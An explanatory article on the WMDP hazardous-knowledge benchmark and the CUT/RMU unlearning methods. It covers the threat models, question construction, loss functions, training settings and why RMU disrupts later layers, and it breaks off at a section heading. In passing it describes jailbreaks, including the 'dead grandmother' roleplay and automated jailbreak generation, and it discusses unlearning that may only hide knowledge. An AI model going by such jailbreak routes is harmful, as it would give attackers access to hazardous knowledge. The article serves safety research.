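# How the WMDP benchmark and RMU unlearning set the agenda for removing hazardous knowledge from language models

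## Why did researchers want a public test of hazardous knowledge?

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, cyber and chemical weapons. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, released it in March 2024 with academic and industry partners. They also introduced a method for removing such knowledge from a language model, first called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning) and soon simplified into RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU reduces a model's accuracy on the biological and cyber questions to only a little better than random guessing, while barely changing its scores on general tests. The benchmark and RMU became the usual targets for later research on removing dangerous knowledge from language models.

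Hazardous knowledge here means information that would help someone build or use a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Publishing that information in a test would help the people the test is meant to hinder, so WMDP is a proxy benchmark whose questions cover closely related material instead.

### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random. In training, the developer runs the model on an enormous amount of text, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

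A language model learns facts by predicting text, without anyone entering them. A model that repeatedly has to continue the phrase "the capital of Australia is" predicts better once its weights somehow carry the answer, so training pushes the answer into the weights. In the same way, if the training text includes papers on how viruses spread, the model picks up some of their content. The model has no entry for a given fact that an engineer could look up and delete, because the weights that carry the fact generally carry other things too.

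A language model processes text through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models discussed here. At each layer, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token, transforms the list and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are called activations, hidden states or representations. The model computes new activations for each text, but its weights stay fixed once training is over. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen body of text, and it changes the weights in small steps, as the original training did. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. RMU is a form of fine-tuning with an unusual objective.

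### Refusal and removal

In early 2024, developers' main defence against misuse was to fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests. This changed how a model responded but left most of its knowledge intact. Users soon found ways around the refusals, known as jailbreaks. TIME's March 2024 article on WMDP described an early one, in which people asked ChatGPT to play a dead grandmother who had worked in a weapons factory. Companies tended to fix each jailbreak as it came to light, but in July 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published a method for generating them systematically, and after that, fixing them one at a time seemed unlikely to work. A modest amount of further fine-tuning could also undo the refusals.

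Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued for removal in *The WMDP Benchmark* on the grounds that a model without hazardous knowledge stays safe even after a successful jailbreak, since an attacker who gets past its refusals still cannot extract that knowledge. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the first release, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, said that existing safeguards taught a model to suppress hazardous knowledge, while unlearning removed it from the model altogether. Suppressed knowledge stays in the weights even though it does not appear in the answers. It was unclear from the start whether RMU removes knowledge or only suppresses it more deeply, and Li and colleagues themselves allowed that a method which changes only three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

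Developers could also keep dangerous texts out of the training data. Li and colleagues saw two drawbacks. Someone could put the information back later by fine-tuning, and most people who work with a model have no say over its training data. Unlearning can start from an existing model, which made it far cheaper to study.

Machine unlearning began as a response to privacy law, which in some places gives people a right to have their data erased. It has two conflicting aims: forgetting the chosen material and retaining everything else. Forgetting alone is trivial, because overwriting the weights with random numbers erases everything. Researchers therefore have to test both what the model should have forgotten and its general knowledge. For general knowledge, they mostly use MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

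The shift from privacy to weapons made it harder both to remove the targeted knowledge and to retain the rest. Someone who invokes a privacy right can point to the records in question, but a developer who wants a model to forget how to enhance a pathogen has no such list. *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue on the release, pointed out that compiling one would itself be a risk, because somebody could leak or steal it. The method therefore has to generalise from a limited sample of related texts to a whole topic. It also has to preserve knowledge with legitimate uses. Defenders need to know how attackers break into computers, and vaccine researchers need a model that knows virology. Li and colleagues wanted the model to keep its knowledge of biosafety protocols, for instance.

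### Scoring a four-option question

WMDP and MMLU score a model in the same way, and the procedure matters for much of what follows. The tester gives the model a question, four options labelled A to D, and a cue for the answer. The model then computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. The tester looks only at the logits of the four letters. Writing $z_A, z_B, z_C, z_D$ for them, the model's probability for A, relative to the other three letters, is

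$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}+e^{z_D}}$$

and likewise for the rest. Suppose the logits are 2, 1, 3 and 0. The probabilities come out at roughly 24%, 9%, 64% and 3%, and the tester records C as the answer. Li and colleagues simply took the letter with the highest logit, which always gives the same choice. They gave the model no worked examples beforehand, a set-up known as zero-shot.

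A model that answers without regard to a question's content is right one time in four on average, so the chance level is 25%. A model that always picks C also scores about 25%, as long as the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. WMDP has 3,668 questions, so luck alone rarely moves a guessing model's score more than about 1.5 percentage points from 25%.

The model does not write an answer during this test. A chatbot that would refuse the question in conversation still has a logit for each of the four answer letters, so refusal training need not lower its score. This is partly why the format is useful for checking what a model has learned, but a low score is harder to interpret. A score near 25% means that the model's preference among the four letters is unrelated to the right answers. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may be damaged in a way that only stops it from using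 what is still in its weights. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, raised this doubt with TIME when WMDP came out. She said that it is easy to test whether a model can respond to questions, but that such a test might not reveal whether the information has really gone.

### An interface or the weights

How much it matters whether knowledge is suppressed or removed depends on what an attacker can access. Most people use the largest commercial models through a chat window or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. They send text and receive text, sometimes with the logits, while the weights and activations stay on the company's machines. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which could bring hazardous knowledge back. As the Center for AI Safety described it, the provider can then apply unlearning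 to the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download it, read its activations, and train it further without going through a company. TIME reported that unlearning won't work for such models because a bad actor could teach them the lost subject again. The Center for AI Safety conceded the same about CUT. Li and colleagues argued that unlearning before release would at least hinder people who use a published model without modifying it, but they too excluded relearning, the return of unlearned knowledge after further training, from the threats they claimed to address.

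Researchers need a model's weights to remove knowledge from it, so academics work almost entirely on open-weight models, as the WMDP team did. But the protection the team claimed was mainly for closed models. This mismatch recurs throughout the later literature.

Interface access also partly addresses the dual-use problem. Li and colleagues proposed that a company serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for vetted users such as virologists and security professionals. The company would then have to verify who its customers are and what they intend, which benchmarks can't help with.

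### The situation in early 2024

The WMDP paper, released in March 2024, opened with the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October 2023 (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The order gave the Commerce Department, acting through the standards agency NIST, 270 days to launch an initiative on "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", and named cybersecurity and biosecurity as areas of concern. That period was still running when the paper appeared. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government, including any on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons. It called for public consultation on open-weight models, citing both their benefits to innovation and the risk that users would remove the safeguards. President Trump revoked the order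 on 20 January 2025 (*Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

Most existing tests belonged to the developers. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours in which biosecurity experts probed the company's model for harmful information. They found that it sometimes produced accurate, detailed material at expert level. Anthropic judged that the advantage to a bad actor was probably small at the time but growing fast, and it kept the details private because it considered them highly sensitive. The company also wanted to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests that it could run repeatedly, but noted that the content of those tests would probably be sensitive too.

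OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet and the other half only the internet. The biologists with model access used a research version that did not refuse. All participants worked through five tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat, and outside experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. Mean accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI summed up the effect as "at most a mild uplift". It published one sample task but withheld the others and the full grading rubric.

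Researchers therefore disagreed about how much danger there was to measure. The research organisation RAND had concluded the same month that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both RAND and OpenAI might have overstated their results. RAND, for example, had looked specifically at the ability to produce a plan. OpenAI said its study, with 100 participants, could have detected only very large effects.

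Li and colleagues criticized evaluations of this kind for being private, which kept outsiders from checking them or using them to develop a remedy. They also objected that each evaluation covered only a handful of specific routes to harm, so a model could do badly on all of them and still be dangerous by some other route. A practical difficulty may have mattered as much as either complaint. Anyone developing an unlearning method has to compare dozens of variants, and nobody can recruit a hundred vetted volunteers for each. A computer can run a multiple-choice test quickly and repeat it cheaply.

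OpenAI had considered automated question sets for its own study but decided against them, arguing that only human participants could reproduce how a real attacker would rephrase prompts, correct mistakes and follow up. This seems right for estimating how dangerous a model is, and WMDP does not answer the objection. It does offer a standard score that any laboratory can compute and try to lower.

The unlearning field already had public tests, but on harmless subjects. In October 2023, researchers at Microsoft had tried to erase the Harry Potter books from a model. In TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues released in early 2024, experimenters teach a model facts about invented authors and then try to make it forget some of them. Because the facts are invented, experimenters can compare the result with a model that never saw them. But neither subject raises the difficulty that hazardous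 biology does, where the knowledge to remove has no sharp boundary with science worth keeping. Li and colleagues observed that no one had shown existing methods could remove scientific knowledge useful to an attacker.

Li and colleagues, who developed both the test and the first method to do well on it, published their paper on 5 March 2024. They came from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, from universities including Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Harvard, and from specialist groups such as SecureBio, which works on biosecurity. The Center for AI Safety counted more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners in all. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, are listed last among the authors. Hendrycks told TIME he hoped that unlearning would become "ubiquitous practice", and Wang told the magazine he wanted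 WMDP to be one of the main benchmarks for every open-source developer.

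## What does WMDP test, and how was it built?

Li and colleagues began with threat models, which set out the steps of an attack and where a language model could help. Academics and technical consultants drew up one each for biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, then wrote questions that an attacker might face along the way. The dataset cost more than $200,000, or about $50 per question in the first release.

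### The threat models

In the biology threat model, an attacker plans what to make, then designs an agent, builds it, tests it and uses the results to revise the design, repeating this cycle before releasing the agent. The same cycle is standard in legitimate bioengineering. The team concentrated on agents that could cause a pandemic, such as influenza and smallpox, because they expected most of the new risk to come from advances in synthetic biology that make such agents easier to obtain or modify. They also included some questions on lethal agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax.

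The planning questions cover the history of biological weapons, published research on making pathogens more transmissible or virulent, and viral vectors, which are viruses modified to carry genetic material into cells. The building questions cover reverse genetics, a set of techniques for reconstructing viruses, and some specialised topics related to pathogen access. The testing and learning questions cover laboratory measurements of a virus's properties. For the release stage, the team relied mostly on the historical questions and added none about pandemic pathogens, which they considered too sensitive. As a result, the benchmark has little coverage of one of the stages where an attacker's knowledge would matter most.

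A common objection is that attackers are limited by access to reagents and equipment rather than by knowledge. Li and colleagues argued that automating and outsourcing laboratory work may loosen those limits, that some kinds of knowledge help attackers get around them, and that knowing about more dangerous agents raises the expected damage even if the limits remain. They did not measure these effects. The team also wanted to test some tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot a failed experiment, though four-option questions seem poorly suited to testing skills that people usually learn in the lab.

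The cybersecurity threat model starts with reconnaissance, when the attacker gathers information about a target. The attacker then looks for a vulnerability, writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of it), launches the exploit, and tries to keep control of the machine undetected. WMDP-Cyber puts most weight on finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. This stage is often the hardest and can take years for a valuable target, but once someone has packaged an exploit into a tool, much less skilled attackers can use it.

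Some of the questions at this stage require the model to interpret source code, low-level machine instructions or raw network data. They test skill as well as recall, so "hazardous knowledge" is a loose description of what WMDP-Cyber measures. Questions about the later stages cover common attack frameworks such as Metasploit, which security professionals also use to test their own systems.

The chemistry threat model covers explosives as well as chemical weapons. Its stages are obtaining materials, synthesis, purification, checking the product, transport and use. An attacker must do all this without attracting attention, usually outside a regulated laboratory and without buying from the large chemical suppliers, so the team counted knowing how to work under those constraints as part of the hazard. One of their eight question categories is general knowledge of the materials and their properties,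 which must overlap a good deal with ordinary chemistry.

### Checking the questions

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. In a separate review for sensitive information, experts in each field used their own judgment of the risk to flag questions, which the team immediately excluded. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts examined each question in those fields. In all, the team removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them as a private test set.

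Outside lawyers then helped the team check the benchmark against US export controls, which cover technical information as well as goods. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations apply to military items, and the Export Administration Regulations apply mainly to items with both civilian and military uses.

The reviewers relied on personal judgement rather than a published threshold, so outsiders can see which questions passed but not how close any came to exclusion. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the benchmark might inadvertently serve as a "roadmap for malicious use" and cited the review as their safeguard. The choice of topics probably protects against misuse at least as much as the review does. For the building stage in biology, for example, they chose areas that consist mainly of knowledge a low-skilled person could find through routine online searches.

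### What the questions stand in for

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three hazard levels. General knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware, should stay in the model. Dangerous knowledge, such as how to produce smallpox or attack a power grid, never appears in WMDP. All the questions come from the level in between, which includes expert virology and the reverse engineering of software. They planned to remove this middle level, hoping that the dangerous knowledge would go with it and the general knowledge would stay.

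The nearby knowledge can be a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous knowledge. A harmless example may help. Suppose a bakery wants to know whether a model can reproduce its secret croissant recipe, but can't put the recipe in a public test. It might ask this instead:

> A baker folds butter into dough in thin layers, shapes the croissants and leaves them to rise at 38 °C. Why do they come out bready instead of flaky?
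>
> A. The heat kills the yeast.
> B. The butter melts into the dough.
> C. The flour loses its gluten.
> D. The sugar caramelises.

The answer is B. This is a component question because anyone using the secret recipe has to keep the layers of butter and dough apart, but the answer does not reveal the recipe. A precursor question might be about published baking experiments that the bakery built on to develop the recipe. A neighbour question might be about a similar pastry whose recipe is public.

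The components in WMDP are parts of cyberweapons, which need a payload that does the damage, a mechanism that triggers it and a way of infecting machines. The team wrote questions about components that are mainly offensive, since removing knowledge of the others would also hurt defenders. Their example of a precursor is research on enhancing existing pathogens, which they regarded as a step towards developing new viruses. They expected a model that unlearned this research to also lose much of its knowledge of that later step. They used neighbours in chemistry, where a single topic such as synthesis can include both mild and very sensitive questions. They collected questions close to the boundary between the two.

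These relationships differ in strength. If a weapon needs every one of its components, losing the knowledge of one is an obstacle, at least until the attacker finds it elsewhere. The case for precursors is weaker. People usually learn the groundwork before the advanced result, but a language model learns from whatever text it receives and may learn the result without the groundwork. The link between neighbours is only a correlation, in that models that have learned the material on one side of the boundary tend to have learned the material on the other.

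### What a score implies

Li and colleagues inferred that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They did not think a high score shows that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

The argument from a low score is that a model that could help someone build a weapon would know the nearby material, and would therefore answer the questions correctly, so a model that only guesses could not help. This argument needs at least three assumptions.

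One assumption behind WMDP's multiple-choice format is that a model which has the knowledge will choose the correct letter. This is reasonable for most ordinary models, though a weak model may struggle with the format. It is much less safe after unlearning, which may only stop the model from using the knowledge without removing it.

The argument also assumes that a model with dangerous knowledge has nearby knowledge too. That is plausible for a model trained on ordinary text, where the two often appear together. But unlearning acts directly on the nearby knowledge, and could weaken it while leaving some of the dangerous knowledge in place. The test would then no longer work as a proxy, even if it had worked well on unmodified models.

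Finally, WMDP tests only the knowledge in a model's own weights. But a user can paste a scientific paper into the prompt, and a model connected to a search engine can look up what it lacks. This limitation matters more because the team deliberately chose some topics that are easy to find online. A model that reasons well could score near 25% and still help an attacker who supplies the missing facts.

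High scores are ambiguous for other reasons too. The experts wrote many of the biology questions from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model might answer from memory without understanding the concept. To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues suggested writing future questions from papers published after a model's training cutoff. They also noted that a multiple-choice score does not show whether a model would give an attacker the information in a useful form when the attacker needed it.

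They proposed that a high score should trigger closer evaluation, such as having biosecurity experts probe the model by hand. This makes sense, since further testing can resolve the uncertainty in the score. But a screening test also has to be accurate for the models it lets through, which here are those with low scores. The team warned that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". They also noted that the questions stay fixed while threats and technologies change.

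### Counts and versions

The three parts of the revised dataset differ a good deal in size. The last column of this table gives the range that would contain about 95% of scores from random guessing.

| Part | Questions | Share of total | Range for guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 35% | 22.6–27.4% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 1,987 | 54% | 23.1–26.9% |
| WMDP-Chem | 408 | 11% | 20.8–29.2% |

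More than half the questions are about cybersecurity, so a single average over the whole benchmark mostly reflects performance in that field. The chemistry part is small enough that a model could easily score 28% by guessing, which would be unlikely on the larger cybersecurity part.

The first release had 4,157 questions. Li and colleagues' code repository notes list two early revisions. In one, on 8 March 2024, three days after the paper appeared, they modified WMDP-Cyber because of a problem with how they had randomised the answer options. If too many correct answers fall under one letter, a model can score above chance by always choosing that letter.

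In the larger revision, on 23 April, the team fixed formatting and character-encoding errors and removed some very long cybersecurity questions that made it awkward to run the test in fixed-size batches. They also removed some biology questions with too little potential for misuse, crediting people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for help. The revised dataset has 489 fewer questions than the first release. The biology removals matter more than the technical fixes because they show that the original expert checks had let through questions that did not belong in a test of hazardous knowledge. Researchers later found other flaws in the remaining questions.

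Li and colleagues switched from CUT to RMU on the same day and reported similar performance. The early results therefore come in two sets, one for CUT with 4,157 questions and one for RMU with 3,668. The May 2024 text, version 7 on the preprint server arXiv, reports RMU and the smaller dataset, as does the abstract published that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

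The current arXiv PDF looks like the most recent account because it cites White House documents from 2025, but it describes the older method, CUT, and the older set of 4,157 questions. Anyone quoting a result should check arXiv's version history to confirm that the method, question count and scores all come from the same version. CUT and RMU scores are not directly comparable because both the method and the test changed. Even an unmodified model can score differently on the two sets of questions.

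### The forget and retain corpora

Unlearning also requires text to train on. Li and colleagues did not allow unlearning methods to use the test questions, so they assembled a forget corpus and a retain corpus for biology, and another pair for cybersecurity.

The biology forget corpus consists of the papers that the experts used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, collected from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The corpus doesn't include the questions themselves, but its closeness to them later affected which methods did well. For the retain corpus, the team sampled papers from across general biology, leaving out those in the forget corpus and using keywords to exclude the hazardous topics.

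For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for passages matching terms such as "firmware extraction" and "network sniffing". They had Mixtral, an open-weight language model, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about offensive hacking, and kept those that scored 9 or higher. They instructed Mixtral to rule out passages that discussed hacking or listed resources without enough detail to act on. The retain corpus came from searches for ordinary computing terms such as "databases" and "operating systems". Unlike the biology forget corpus, which matches the benchmark document by document, the cybersecurity forget corpus matches it by topic.

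The team did not try to unlearn chemistry. They considered WMDP-Chem useful for measuring hazards, but were unsure whether removing chemistry knowledge would be worth the damage to a model's general abilities. They thought biology was the best candidate for unlearning, because some biological knowledge is mainly useful for attacks. For instance, a model could lose the history of bioweapons programmes without becoming much less useful for developing countermeasures. Most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to defenders as well as attackers.

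Li and colleagues also built three practice tasks from MMLU, in which a model has to forget economics, law or physics and keep the other subjects. They chose these subjects because each was fairly separate from the rest of MMLU and had enough questions for a useful test. The forget corpora come from openly licensed textbooks, ranging from high-school to graduate level. Researchers can use the tasks to compare unlearning methods without handling hazardous material.

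In their own experiments on hazardous knowledge, the team used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the specialised retain corpora, which they released for others to try. They found that unlearning worked better when the retained text was very different from the forgotten text, since training on closely related material could reteach the model what it was supposed to lose. But general Wikipedia text gives a method little guidance on how to separate hazardous virology from the ordinary virology it should leave alone.

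## How does RMU change a model?

RMU trains a model so that, a few layers in, any text on a hazardous subject produces roughly the same large activations, regardless of its content. The later layers then receive little information about the text, so the model gives wrong or meaningless answers. RMU grew out of CUT, a more elaborate method whose central idea turned out to be unnecessary.

### CUT and the novice direction

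CUT borrowed from representation engineering, a line of research in which experimenters steer a model by changing its activations in a chosen direction. The activations for one token form a vector, meaning a list of numbers that has a length and a direction. Li and colleagues wanted a vector that stood for not knowing a subject. To get one for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system), they ran the model on the sentence "You are a novice at penetration testing" and again on "You are an expert at penetration testing". They recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the second set from the first:

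$$h = M_{\text{frozen}}(\text{novice}) - M_{\text{frozen}}(\text{expert})$$

$M_{\text{frozen}}$ stands for the activations of the original model, which stays unchanged. The team computed one such vector for each of six cybersecurity keywords and each of the six topic categories in WMDP-Bio.

They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, whose activations are written $M_{\text{updated}}$, to reduce this forget loss on text $x_f$ from the forget corpus:

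$$\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(x_f) - \left( M_{\text{frozen}}(x_f) + c \cdot h \right) \right\|^2$$

The double bars with the exponent mean a vector's squared length, the sum of the squares of its numbers. The loss reaches zero when the trained copy's activations equal the original ones plus $c$ times the novice vector. The team set $c$ to 50. For each batch of text, the program picked one of the subject's novice vectors at random.

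A model told "You are a novice" still has all its knowledge, so the difference between the two prompts may mostly reflect how the model imitates a beginner. Li and colleagues nevertheless argued in the first release that these vectors gave more precise control than a generic direction would.

But the WMDP researchers later found that CUT's gains came from making the activations larger and that the novice direction contributed little. Adding almost any vector multiplied by 50 makes an activation much larger, and the increase in size disrupted the model. They therefore replaced the novice vectors with a random one in RMU, and performance stayed about the same.

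The replacement changed the form of the target as well as its direction. CUT's target contained the original activations, $M_{\text{frozen}}(x_f)$, so a model that met it exactly would keep everything it had computed about the text, shifted by a constant amount. RMU's target leaves out the original activations and is the same for every token. The comparison therefore does not fully isolate the effect of direction, but it shows that the method works without any representation of a novice.

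CUT used both keywords and a forget corpus to specify which subject to remove. RMU dropped the novice vectors, which also removed the keywords, so only the forget corpus specifies the subject.

### The two losses

RMU's forget loss for one text is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{n_f} \sum_{t \in x_f} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c \cdot u \right\|^2$$

and its retain loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{n_r} \sum_{t \in x_r} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \right\|^2$$

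Training reduces the weighted total

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x_f$ is a text from the forget corpus and $x_r$ a text from the retain corpus. They contain $n_f$ and $n_r$ tokens.
- $t$ is one token of the text, read in context. The same word can have different activations in two different passages.
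- $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the vector of activations for that token in the copy under training, at one chosen layer $\ell$. $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the vector at the same layer of the original model.
- $u$ is a random vector of length 1, which stays the same throughout training.
- $c$ is the length that the activations on hazardous text should reach.
- $\alpha$ sets how heavily changes on ordinary text count against the model.

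The forget loss trains the model to produce the same activation vector at every token of every hazardous text, while the retain loss penalizes any change in activations on ordinary text. Both are averages over tokens, so a long document counts no more than a short one.

To draw $u$, the program picks each number at random between 0 and 1, then scales the vector to length 1. RMU uses separate vectors for biology and cybersecurity, but because all their numbers are positive, the two point in broadly similar directions. For vectors with thousands of numbers, the cosine similarity is about 0.75, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

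### The training loop

Before training starts, the program makes a second copy of the model, draws the two random vectors and scales each to length $c$. It then repeats the following steps.

1. It runs a batch of biology papers from the forget corpus through the copy under training, reads off the activations at layer $\ell$, and computes the forget loss against the biology vector.
2. It runs a batch of Wikitext, the retain corpus, through both copies and computes the retain loss from the difference between them.
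3. It adds the two losses, with the retain loss multiplied by $\alpha$, and works out how a small change in each adjustable weight would affect the total.
4. It adjusts those weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total.
5. It does the same with a batch of cybersecurity text and the cybersecurity vector, then returns to biology.

Training alternates between the subjects so that the model's behavior on one doesn't drift during a long stretch of training on the other. The retain loss is zero in the first round because the two copies of the model are still identical. It affects training only after the forget loss has changed the weights.

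The program adjusts weights only in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. Li and colleagues found that this was enough in practice. It also saves a lot of memory, because the program doesn't have to track how the loss depends on the model's other weights. This let them work on a model with 34 billion weights. The layers after $\ell$ don't affect the loss and stay unchanged.

Even within the three layers, most of the weights stay fixed. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. The team changed only the MLPs, which they believed store a model's knowledge. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a 2024 note by two researchers who examined the team's unlearned Zephyr-7B, adds that the code changes only the MLPs' output weights. An MLP consists of thousands of units called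 neurons. A neuron's input weights determine which activations make it respond, and its output weights determine what it then adds to the token's vector. In Zephyr-7B, three layers have about 176 million MLP output weights, or 2.4% of the model.

The loop doesn't use the model's predictions of the next token, which ordinary fine-tuning depends on.

### Settings

The team used three open-weight models: Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral-7B; Yi-34B, a larger chat model; and Mixtral, which they had also used to filter the cybersecurity corpus.

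| Model | Layer $\ell$ | Layers changed | $c$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 13, 14, 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral | 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 300 | 1,600 |

"Layer 7" means the output of layer 7, which *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* calls the start of layer 8, so the two accounts can look inconsistent.

The target length $c$ is 46 times greater for Yi-34B and Mixtral than for Zephyr-7B. What counts as a large activation depends on the model and the layer, so the value of $c$ used for one model is a poor guide to the right value for another. The same is true of $\alpha$. When the original activations are short compared with $c$, the forget loss starts near $c^2$, which is about 42 for Zephyr-7B and 90,000 for the other two. An $\alpha$ of 1,200 therefore gives the retain loss far more relative weight for Zephyr-7B than for the other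 two models.

Researchers have to find these settings by trial and error. For CUT, Li and colleagues tried every layer from the third to the last, values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 10,000, and between 10 and 1,000 batches of training, and settled on an $\alpha$ of 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B. Anyone applying RMU to a new model has to run a similar search, and a poor result may only mean that the search missed the right combination.

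### A four-number example

Zephyr-7B has 4,096 activations per token, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. Let

$$u = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$$

which has length 1, because four times 0.25 is 1. With $c = 6.5$, the target is

$$c \cdot u = (3.25,\ 3.25,\ 3.25,\ 3.25)$$

Suppose that a token in a hazardous text currently has the activation $(1, 0, -1, 0.5)$. Its length is $\sqrt{1 + 0 + 1 + 0.25} = 1.5$. Subtracting the target gives $(-2.25, -3.25, -4.25, -2.75)$, so the forget loss is

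$$5.0625 + 10.5625 + 18.0625 + 7.5625 = 41.25$$

This reaches zero only when all four numbers rise to 3.25, which increases the vector's length from 1.5 to 6.5.

If the weight changes move each of the four activations for a token of ordinary text by 0.01, the retain loss is $4 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0004$. Weighted by 1,200, this adds 0.48 to the total, which is small beside the forget loss of 41.25. But the penalty grows with the square of the drift. If each activation moves by 0.1, the weighted penalty is 48, which is more than meeting the forget target perfectly would take off the total.

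The real model's activations can drift much less. With 4,096 numbers, a drift of 0.01 in each would add about 490 to the loss after weighting, while the forget loss starts at around 42. Training therefore can't lower the total by pushing all text towards the target. It has to find weight changes that strongly affect virology papers and hacking tutorials but barely affect Wikipedia articles, so the model must respond to something that distinguishes the hazardous texts. The activations it already computes for a text's subject are a natural candidate.

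In the same example, most of the forget loss comes from length. The token's activation has a part along $u$, with length 0.25, and a perpendicular part that holds everything else about the token. The part along $u$ falls short of the target by 6.25, which contributes $6.25^2 = 39.06$ of the 41.25 loss. The perpendicular part contributes the remaining 2.19, or about 5%. With $c = 300$, its share would fall to about 0.002%. Matching the target exactly would remove everything specific to the token, but in practice the loss mostly pushes the model to add a long vector along $u$ and does very little to remove what was there before.

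### Why the later layers cannot use the result

Each layer in these models adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. A large vector added at layer 7 therefore stays in the total through every later layer unless something cancels it. The later layers can't cancel it, because they were trained on ordinary activations and RMU doesn't adjust them to the new ones.

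The models also rescale the running total to a standard size before each layer uses it. Rescaling shrinks everything in the total by the same factor, so a large added vector leaves the original content much smaller than usual. Suppose a token keeps its original activation, of length 1.5, and gains a random vector of length 6.5. The total is then nearly 7 units long, and after rescaling the original content is only about a fifth of its normal size. With an added vector of length 300, the original content would be about half a percent of normal.

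Measurements on Zephyr-7B are consistent with this account. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* ran hazardous prompts through the original and the unlearned model and compared the activations at the last token, from which a model computes its next word or its choice among A, B, C and D. The activations began to differ sharply right after layer 7, where the unlearned model's activations also jumped in length. The note describes the added vector as "junk" that floods the residual stream.

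Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give a more formal account. They assume that unlearning has succeeded completely, so that every token of a hazardous text has the activation $c \cdot u + \varepsilon$ at layer $\ell$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small random error. Write $g$ for everything the later layers do, $J$ for the matrix that describes how $g$ responds to small changes in its input, and $W$ for the final step that turns activations into logits. The logits for the next token are then approximately

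$$W\left( g(c \cdot u) + J \varepsilon \right)$$

The first term is the same for every hazardous text, and the second is noise. If so, the model's preference among the four answer letters hardly depends on the question, so the model should score close to 25%.

The conclusion depends on $\varepsilon$ being random. If $\varepsilon$ contains remnants of the original activation, some information about the question still reaches the later layers in weakened form. Such remnants are likely because the loss does so little to remove them. Dang and colleagues also argue that a larger $c$ should make the logits more random, but they acknowledge that the later layers are too nonlinear for a complete analysis.

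They disturbed the activations in unmodified copies of Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and measured how much the output of each later layer changed relative to its size. The change was smaller in deeper layers, which suggests that RMU needs a larger vector to have the same effect late in a model. They also found that the forget loss fails to converge where the activations on hazardous text are already longer than $c$. With a fixed $c$, RMU therefore works best in early layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, instead sets the target length for each text to a multiple of the length of its activations in the original model, according to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025).

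### No term for deleting a fact

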